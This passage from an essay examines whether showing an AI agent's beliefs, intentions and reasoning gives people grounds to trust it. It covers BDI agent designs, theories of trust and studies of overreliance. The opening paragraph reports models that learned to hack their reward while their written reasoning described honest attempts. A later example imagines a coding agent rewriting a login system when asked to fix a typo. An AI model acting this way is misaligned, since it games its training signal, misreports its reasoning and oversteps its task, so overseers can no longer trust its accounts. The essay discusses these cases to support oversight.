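Keeping such penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs that applied a standard penalty to openly available models for drifting too far from their earlier behaviour. The penalty did not target the reasoning in particular, yet the models learned to hack the reward while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem.

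Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the written steps. Even a faithful chain of thought would then show only part of what led to an action.

A more hopeful possibility is to train models directly for faithful reasoning, using a definition proposed in *Position* (2026). A tester changes the factors in the question that the model's reasoning gave as decisive, then asks the model again. The reasoning is faithful if the new answer is the one it implied. GPT-5.2's answer about the car would fail this test. Researchers have mostly used such measures to evaluate models, but *Position* argues that developers could also reward models for passing.

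### Putting BDI structures around a language model

Another response is to stop relying on the model's account and give the agent explicit beliefs, goals and intentions that ordinary code stores and enforces. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys attempts to combine BDI agents with machine learning and sorts them by which part of the agent the learned model supplies, such as its beliefs, its goals or its choice of plan. It also warns of a trend towards "eliminativism", in which developers treat explicit mental states as unnecessary because a language model works well enough without them.

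*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Beliefs become the agent's memory, desires become goals and limits, and intentions become adopted plans and pending tool calls. The language model may propose a belief or draft a plan, but the surrounding program decides whether to adopt it, checks whether it still makes sense, and triggers a new plan if it doesn't. This is fairly close to the 1988 design for Rosie, with the language model replacing the process that proposes options.

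Nowaczyk's example is an agent that looks after batteries in a fleet of self-driving vehicles. An alert reports that one vehicle is too hot. The language model suggests that recent fast charging in warm weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes to fetch more detailed temperatures, run a simulation, and limit the vehicle's power if the risk is too high. Ordinary code checks each proposed call against the rules. If the simulated risk exceeds a set limit, a supervising program authorises the power limit, which an operator can reverse. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person.

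A display could present all of this as beliefs and intentions, but the items would not relate to the action in the same way.

| Item on the display | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on acceptable risk | People | Code compares the simulated risk with it and blocks or allows the action |
| Intention to reduce power | Model proposes, code approves | Code carries it out |
| Belief that the risk is too high | Simulation | Code acts on it directly |
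| Belief that fast charging caused the heat | Model | May influence the model's next proposal, but no code depends on it |
| Explanation for the operator | Model | Nothing |

The first three items cause the action in the same sense as the beer robot's beliefs and plans do. An operator who reads that the agent reduced the power because the risk exceeded the limit has the true reason for the approval, which is the last step before the action. But the display can't show why the model proposed reducing the power rather than, say, calling a mechanic. The operator has only the model's text to explain that choice, and this text has all the problems of a chain of thought.

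The screen would label both the simulated risk and the guess about fast charging as "beliefs". A careful designer would distinguish them, much as a display for the beer robot could show which beliefs came from perception and which the programmer had typed in.

Even a separately stored plan is an intention in the BDI sense only if something in the program makes the agent act on it, or at least makes it explicitly drop an item before doing something else. Many coding agents already store their plans in a structured task list. Of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 535 had both a task list and plans in prose, and the two matched poorly, with an average score of 0.275 out of 1. This was partly because the task list usually followed the developer's request, while the prose covered the next few steps in the code. A developer who watched the list would therefore have learned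 little about what the agent was about to do.

### What the tests cover

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of BDI concepts in both ways. Its ontology is a formal vocabulary for mental states and the relations between them, built for answering questions such as which beliefs motivated a desire and which plan an intention specifies.

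One line of experiments tested whether giving language models the vocabulary helped them detect logical inconsistencies and produce coherent descriptions of mental states. A model can do well on these tests and still act for reasons unrelated to its descriptions. The other line connected the vocabulary to SEMAS, a rule-based platform for BDI agents, where the program converts stored data into beliefs, applies its rules to them, and converts the results back into data. These states do drive behaviour, but no language model chooses the actions. Neither line of experiments tested the harder case, in which a language model proposes actions and explicit states govern them.

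Nowaczyk's vehicle agent is an illustration, not an experiment, so it provides no evidence that the design works. The earlier demonstration of AgentSPEX, which puts a language model's steps in an explicit file, covered one small module.

For such an agent, the most direct test would be to change only one stored state. An experimenter could replace the alarming temperatures in the vehicle agent's memory with normal ones, and do the same for the simulation. If the agent still proposed to reduce the power, the displayed belief did not cause the proposal. This test applies the definition in *Position* to the memory instead of the question. However, an agent may have two sufficient reasons for an action, so that removing either one changes nothing. The experimenter would therefore have to remove them together as well as separately.

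Separate tests measure how often the agent succeeds, which none of these states show. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose asking an agent how confident it is in each task and comparing its answers with the results. Calibration is good if the agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks in which it is 80% confident. Discrimination is good if it is more confident in the tasks it completes than in the ones it fails. As with Ana and Ben, calibration alone would not help anyone tell the good diagnoses from the bad ones.

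Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability overall. They list predictability, which covers both of these measures, among the areas that most need research. Confidence is one of the few things an agent can report about itself that a developer can check without access to the model's internals, by comparing it with the agent's results.

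## What a true report of beliefs and intentions proves about trustworthiness

A developer can check a coding agent's stated confidence against its results. But a list of beliefs and intentions usually comes without results, so the reader has to decide whether to rely on the agent by reasoning from the list. That reasoning has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The report matches the states that the agent has stored.
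2. Those states drive what the agent does.
3. The agent's beliefs are true.
4. Its goals are good, and it chooses its plans competently.
5. It will go on acting this well in new situations.
6. Therefore, the agent is trustworthy.

The first two premises together amount to fidelity. The table shows what each premise contributes, using a hypothetical hospital robot that carries medicine from the pharmacy to the wards and has a screen on its lid. In each row, only one premise is false.

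| False premise | What happens |
|---|---|
| The report matches the stored states | The robot has stored an intention to take insulin to Ward 5, and it correctly goes there. The screen reads "Ward 3" because a programmer typed that into the message during a test. |
| The states drive the action | The screen accurately shows the stored intention to go to Ward 5. The driving software ignores this record and reads the ward from the label on the box, which also happens to be Ward 5. |
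| The beliefs are true | The robot believes that Mr Hall is in bed 12 and takes his insulin there. He moved to another ward an hour ago. |
| The goals are good and the plans competent | The robot's goal is to make as many deliveries per hour as possible. It correctly believes that a patient on a distant ward urgently needs a heart drug, and it leaves that delivery until last. |
| It will act this well in new situations | The robot works perfectly for a year. Then a fire alarm stops the lifts, and it waits outside one, blocking the way to the stairs. |

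In the first two rows the medicine arrives, so those robots may be good at their job. The nurse has lost only her evidence about them, which matters when something changes. For example, if the patient moves to Ward 7 and the nurse corrects the stored intention, the robot that reads the label still drives to Ward 5.

In the last three rows the report is true, but a patient could still be harmed. Fidelity guarantees only the first two premises. It helps with the others if the reader can add knowledge or judgement. A nurse who knows where Mr Hall is can catch the false belief, and a pharmacist who sees the goal can object to it. The fire alarm is harder, because a screen of current beliefs and intentions doesn't show what the robot would do in a situation that has not come up. An engineer could look in the plan library for what the robot does when the lifts stop, or test it with a model checker,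 but only if somebody had thought of fire alarms.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Researchers who study trust between people at work divide up trustworthiness in a more familiar way. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. Three qualities make a person worth trusting in this way.

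| Quality | Meaning | What a display can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skill in a particular area | Beliefs that a reader can check, and assumptions nobody has tested | How often the agent succeeds |
| Benevolence | Wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit | Goals that concern that person | Whose interests those goals serve |
| Integrity | Keeping to principles that the other person accepts | Commitments and rules | Whether the agent will keep to them |

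Benevolence is the hardest of the three to judge from a screen. Suppose everything a shopping assistant displays is true, including its goal of finding the user a good pair of shoes, but its maker has given it plans for searching only the shop that pays a commission. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even when each disclosed fact is accurate.

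A display could do much more to show integrity, because Mayer and colleagues count the match between a person's words and actions as evidence of it. Suppose the hospital robot announced 200 deliveries last month, completed 188, and dropped nine with notice and three without. The nurse would learn more from those four numbers than from any single screen. A BDI agent's log should contain all the data needed to calculate them.

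An agent can be predictable without being trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can predict exactly how this boss will react to bad news, so they keep it to themselves. The robot that maximises deliveries per hour is just as predictable once the screen shows its goal, and a nurse with a heart patient would be wise to fetch the drug herself. The display helps her by showing her when not to rely on the robot.

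Using a display to build trust as Mayer and colleagues define it is also slightly odd, because a nurse who watches the screen all shift is supervising the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* similarly says that, beyond some threshold, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust them. A new robot may need supervision. But an experimenter would have to see what people do once they can no longer watch the display to find out whether it has given them grounds for trust.

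### Trust as a set of beliefs

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory of trust is the most encouraging one for designers of BDI displays. Some economists and sociologists treat trust as an estimate of the probability that someone will do what one wants. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) object that this estimate must be based on something, such as what the person is like. A father worried about the boy walking his daughter home, for example, will ask his son about the boy's character rather than ask for a probability.

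For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust consists largely of beliefs about the other party: that they are competent, have decided to do the task, and are stable enough not to change their mind. Trusting an agent with a mind therefore requires a model of that mind, and they explicitly connect their theory to the BDI approach. An agent that stores and displays its intention can directly supply the belief that it has decided to do the task. With a person, the truster would have to infer this or take the person's word for it.

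They also give a formula for the degree of trust. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\text{trust} = \text{opportunity} \times \text{ability} \times \text{intention} \times \text{persistence}$$

The four factors measure, each from 0 to 1, how sure the truster is that circumstances allow the action, that the agent can do it, that the agent intends to do it, and that the agent will stick to that intention. The formula treats the factors as independent.

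Suppose the nurse's figures are 0.9 for opportunity, 0.8 for ability, 0.5 for intention and 0.9 for persistence. Her degree of trust is their product, 0.32. If she then reads on the screen that the robot intends to bring the insulin, and believes it completely, the figure for intention rises to 1 and her trust doubles to 0.65. Knowing that intention can't raise her trust any further, however accurate the display is. If the screen also showed that the robot keeps its intention to deliver until it has made the delivery or someone cancels it, persistence might rise to 1 as well. Her trust would then be 0.72, with her remaining doubt being about the corridor and the robot's skill.

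The separate factors behind trust matter more than the total. Castelfranchi and Falcone contrast someone who trusts a person completely but thinks the task impossible with someone who finds the task easy but doubts the person. Both might estimate the same chance of success, but the first should make the task easier, while the second should find somebody else or work on the person's motives. A nurse who sees that the robot still intends to come but believes the corridor is blocked can clear the corridor. She would not know to do that from a confidence score of 65% alone, which is probably the best reason to display beliefs and intentions separately.

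But the formula measures the nurse's certainty, and she may be certain of something false. If she reads "bed 12" and assumes that the robot has checked who is in it, her trust rises without evidence. Castelfranchi and Falcone call such beliefs faith, and they count trust beyond what the other party deserves as a form of over-confidence. They also allow for a threshold of acceptable damage, so a nurse may refuse to hand over a drug that could kill the wrong patient, however unlikely a mistake is.

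Their theory also gives some support to short displays. Gathering evidence takes time, so people should stop when more evidence would not help the decision enough to justify the time. Someone using a robot to send clean towels to a ward, for example, hardly needs to read its beliefs.

### Explanation, recourse and verification

Winikoff, who designed the coffee agent's explanations, doesn't think explanations are enough for trust. He thinks appropriate trust in an autonomous system has at least three prerequisites: the system can explain its decisions, people it harms have some recourse, and its developers have verified how it behaves.

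The case for explaining an action is strongest when the action is right but seems wrong. In an article for The Conversation, Winikoff imagines software that assigns rescuers to places after a disaster. A rescuer may find an assignment odd even though it is best for the whole operation, and is unlikely to trust it without an explanation. Rosie reaching for the contrast knob is a smaller example.

Recourse is needed because no system is perfect. Winikoff suggests either legal action or insurance, perhaps modelled on New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, since an individual who sues a multinational manufacturer is badly outmatched. A true report of the robot's beliefs can be very good evidence about who is responsible for an error, even if it gave the nurse little reason to trust the robot beforehand. Suppose Mr Hall's insulin reaches the wrong bed, and the log shows that the robot believed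 he was in bed 12. If that belief came from a ward list that nobody had updated, the fault is probably the hospital's. If the robot misread a correct list, the manufacturer needs to explain the error.

Verification covers decisions the agent has not yet had to make, which a display of its current state cannot. Together, the three prerequisites deal with most of the premises, but none of them ensures that the robot's belief about bed 12 is true. Explanation shows the states behind an action, verification tests decisions across many situations, and recourse provides a way to deal with the errors that still occur.

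Mayer and colleagues would describe recourse differently, because they argue that strong external controls can produce cooperation without trust by removing much of the risk. A hospital that insures itself against a robot's mistakes may sensibly use the robot without trusting it very much. Compensation also doesn't improve the robot or prevent the patient from getting the wrong drug. Winikoff could reply that people rely on imperfect doctors and drivers under similar arrangements, which seems a fair point.

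Winikoff calls his prerequisites for trust "educated guesses" in The Conversation, because nobody had yet done the experiments that would test them. Winikoff (2024) also argues in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* that most research explains single components, while real systems have several. The hospital robot has a camera, a map, a planner and driving software, so even a perfect account of the planner's beliefs and intentions explains only the planner.

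### Relying on a machine and trusting it

Some philosophers would reject the argument's conclusion even if every premise were true. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from mere reliance. On her account, trusting people means depending on their good will, and only someone who trusts can be betrayed. Her example is Kant's neighbours, who are said to have used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

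The nurse is in the same position as the neighbours. She can learn from the screen where the robot is going, but the robot's intention has no good will behind it that she could depend on. She can feel betrayed by the maker if the maker dishonestly designed the screen to hide something.

Another of Baier's examples is more favourable to displays. A babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. She means well, but what she does is untrustworthy because the parents entrusted her only with the child. Trust usually leaves the other party some discretion, and people normally recognise its limits, but programs are often bad at this. If the babysitter's intentions had been on a screen, the parents could have stopped her before she started. A coding agent asked to fix a typo gives its user the same chance if it lists "rewrite the login system" before taking that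 step, and this works even if the agent has no good will.

The philosopher Karen Jones first held a view close to Baier's, in which trust includes expecting the other person to be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. She later dropped the good will requirement. In her newer view, a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to act, whatever their further motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view still excludes some motives, such as indifference.

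A programmer could imitate part of this. The hospital robot could store the belief that a nurse is waiting and, for that reason, refuse to drop her delivery for a slightly more convenient one. The screen could show that belief beside the intention. Jones's account seems to imply that the robot would merely be running a rule that mentions the reason, not finding the reason compelling, but the rule would still be well worth having.

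Katherine Hawley's account is the easiest for a machine to satisfy. She holds that acting in accordance with one's commitments is enough to be trustworthy in some respect, whatever the motive, and that a role can confer a commitment. A display of the machine's commitments and a log of what the machine did would then contain nearly everything a person needs to know. But the commitment to bring the insulin seems more likely to be the hospital's than the robot's. Hawley's account also has critics, such as Andrew Kirton, who describes an enlisted sailor in the water who trusted his rescuers to ignore their commitment to save the officers first and felt betrayed when they kept it.

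Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can only rely on AI, not trust it. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that it cannot betray anyone and has neither good will nor a normative commitment to the person. He worries that talk of "trustworthy AI" moves responsibility away from those who build and use the systems. *Keep Trusting* reports that Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

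Others use the word "trust" more broadly. In *Trust*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020) hold that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as other people. Ordinary speakers seem to agree, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026). The review cites a study in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

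Who is right in this dispute matters little to the nurse's decision about the insulin, because Lee and See's definition of trust never required good will and everybody in the dispute accepts that reliance can be more or less reasonable. The dispute does affect what a designer should put on the screen. "Going to Ward 5" supports reliance, and the robot can do what the message says, whereas "I care about getting this to you" encourages the kind of trust that Baier describes, though nothing in the program corresponds to caring.

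### Holding an agent to its intention

When a colleague announces an intention, other people can predict what she will do and also hold her to it. If she drops the intention without telling them, they can ask why, complain, and be more cautious about relying on her next time. Whether people can hold a program to its intention in the same way depends partly on whether the intention it stores is an intention in Bratman's sense.

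A program's intentions can rule out conflicting options and resist reconsideration, as Bratman describes, and Rosie's do both. The beer robot's intentions fit his description less well, because each lasts for about one move and hardly anything in the robot filters options. The word "intention" may therefore mean quite different things on two agents' screens.

Intentions in Bratman's sense are also subject to norms. A person who notices that two of their intentions conflict is under pressure to give one up. In a program, consistency depends on what the programmer built in. When the hospital robot abandons a delivery without telling anyone, reproaching it is pointless. The nurse complains to the hospital, and the hospital complains to the manufacturer.

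So a robot, unlike a human colleague, faces no consequences for abandoning an intention it has displayed. Its designer can instead fix the conditions under which it drops an intention, make it send a notice whenever it does, and use a model checker to prove that the program never skips the notice. No colleague can offer such a proof. Without one, or at least a long track record, the displayed intention describes what the program is doing now but gives no assurance about what it will do next.

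### What the word "belief" adds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the best defence of using mental words for machines. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he observes that someone playing against a chess computer does much better by assuming that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move than by thinking about its circuits. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. On his view, any system whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its inner state would make them more genuine.

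By this standard, the labels "belief" and "intention" are justified for a BDI agent if they help people predict its behavior, and they often do. Someone who knows that the beer robot believes the fridge is empty can predict that it will order more beer.

The intentional stance assumes rationality. A person playing against a chess computer credits it with the beliefs it ought to have in its situation. A nurse who reads "Mr Hall is in bed 12" will likewise assume that the robot would notice if the bed were empty, wonder why and ask somebody. But the program may be unable to do any of this, and may contain only a record with a name and a number, and a plan that ends when the tray opens.

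In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized programmers for naming a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then misleading themselves and others about what it does. He proposed calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still found it convincing. The same test works on an agent's display, where "I intend to bring Mr Hall his insulin" would become "running plan 7, destination bed 12". The second version sounds much less reassuring, and it would prompt a careful nurse to check who is in bed 12.

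Few nurses would want to read plan numbers all day, so a sensible compromise would be to keep the ordinary words and add the information the program relies on, as in "Going to bed 12, listed as Mr Hall's at 9:00". Dennett's argument gives a designer no reason to object, since the longer line makes the robot easier to predict.

### Human colleagues

Applied strictly, the five premises would rule out most human colleagues, whose reports about themselves are often unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Position made a large difference, with 40% choosing the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

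Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause. In several of their studies, outside observers guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Language models may do slightly better than people here, since Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than another model's explanations did. A BDI agent does better than both if its report comes from the records it used to select its plan.

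But Nisbett and Wilson were writing mainly about the causes of behavior. They accepted that people know more about their own plans than observers do. A porter who says he is going to Ward 5 is probably right, even if his explanation for choosing the east corridor is a guess. To coordinate with him, a teammate needs to know where he is going more than why he chose that route.

Even so, human plans guide action rather loosely. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman describes someone about to canoe through rapids. The canoeist may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut across to the right. Once the canoe is in the rapids, the canoeist's moves depend on skill and the current. The plan helps by putting the canoeist in a good position to use that skill. Suchman was criticising designers who treated plans as programs that control what people do, and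 she studied people struggling with a photocopier whose help system was built on that assumption.

A Jason agent executes the steps of its plan, so the assumption that Suchman rejected for people is roughly true of the robot. A nurse who reads the robot's plan as she would a porter's may expect the robot to improvise when bed 12 is empty. The more closely an agent follows its displayed plan, the better the display predicts its actions in ordinary conditions, but the less anyone should count on the agent when conditions change.

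People get by with colleagues' unreliable reports of their reasons because they have other evidence. They know a colleague's training and record, and they share enough background to guess what he will do in a fire. They can expect a porter, for example, to keep the stairs clear without being told. A robot's report of its reasons can be far more reliable than a porter's, but its behaviour in a situation that nobody planned for is much harder to predict.

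### Following robots and explanations that are wrong

People may not use a display as evidence, whatever it proves. In the experiment reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot led 26 participants, one at a time, to a meeting room. It navigated badly for half of them. Then a fire alarm went off, smoke filled the hallway, and the robot pointed away from the door they had come in through. All 26 followed it. In small follow-up studies, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

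The participants had some reason to follow the robot. Someone in a smoky corridor has little time, and may suppose that a robot stationed there for emergencies handles them better than it finds meeting rooms. Still, the participants had seen direct evidence of the robot's performance, which the screens in most of the earlier cases did not provide, and that evidence did not change what they did.

People's reported trust can also differ from how they act. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. They distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness for a related reason, and find mixed evidence on whether making AI systems interpretable raises trust.

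Explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the team's results compared with recommendations alone. Mirsky and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the wider literature, adding that people may accept a recommendation because its rationale is fluent, even if the rationale does not identify the real basis for the recommendation.

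Later studies show when explanations help people reject wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed its wrong answers less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. They seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they stood to gain. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a study of 308 people, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answer came with sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

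A contradiction and a box drawn around the wrong cup are both easy to spot. The mistakes in the Australian vehicle experiments were harder to find, because people had to compare a map with a graph. An error in the hospital robot's belief about bed 12 would be easier to spot than those mistakes but harder than the wrong cup. A nurse at the bedside can compare the name on the screen with the patient's wristband in a second or two, but from the nurses' station she would have to walk to the bed first.
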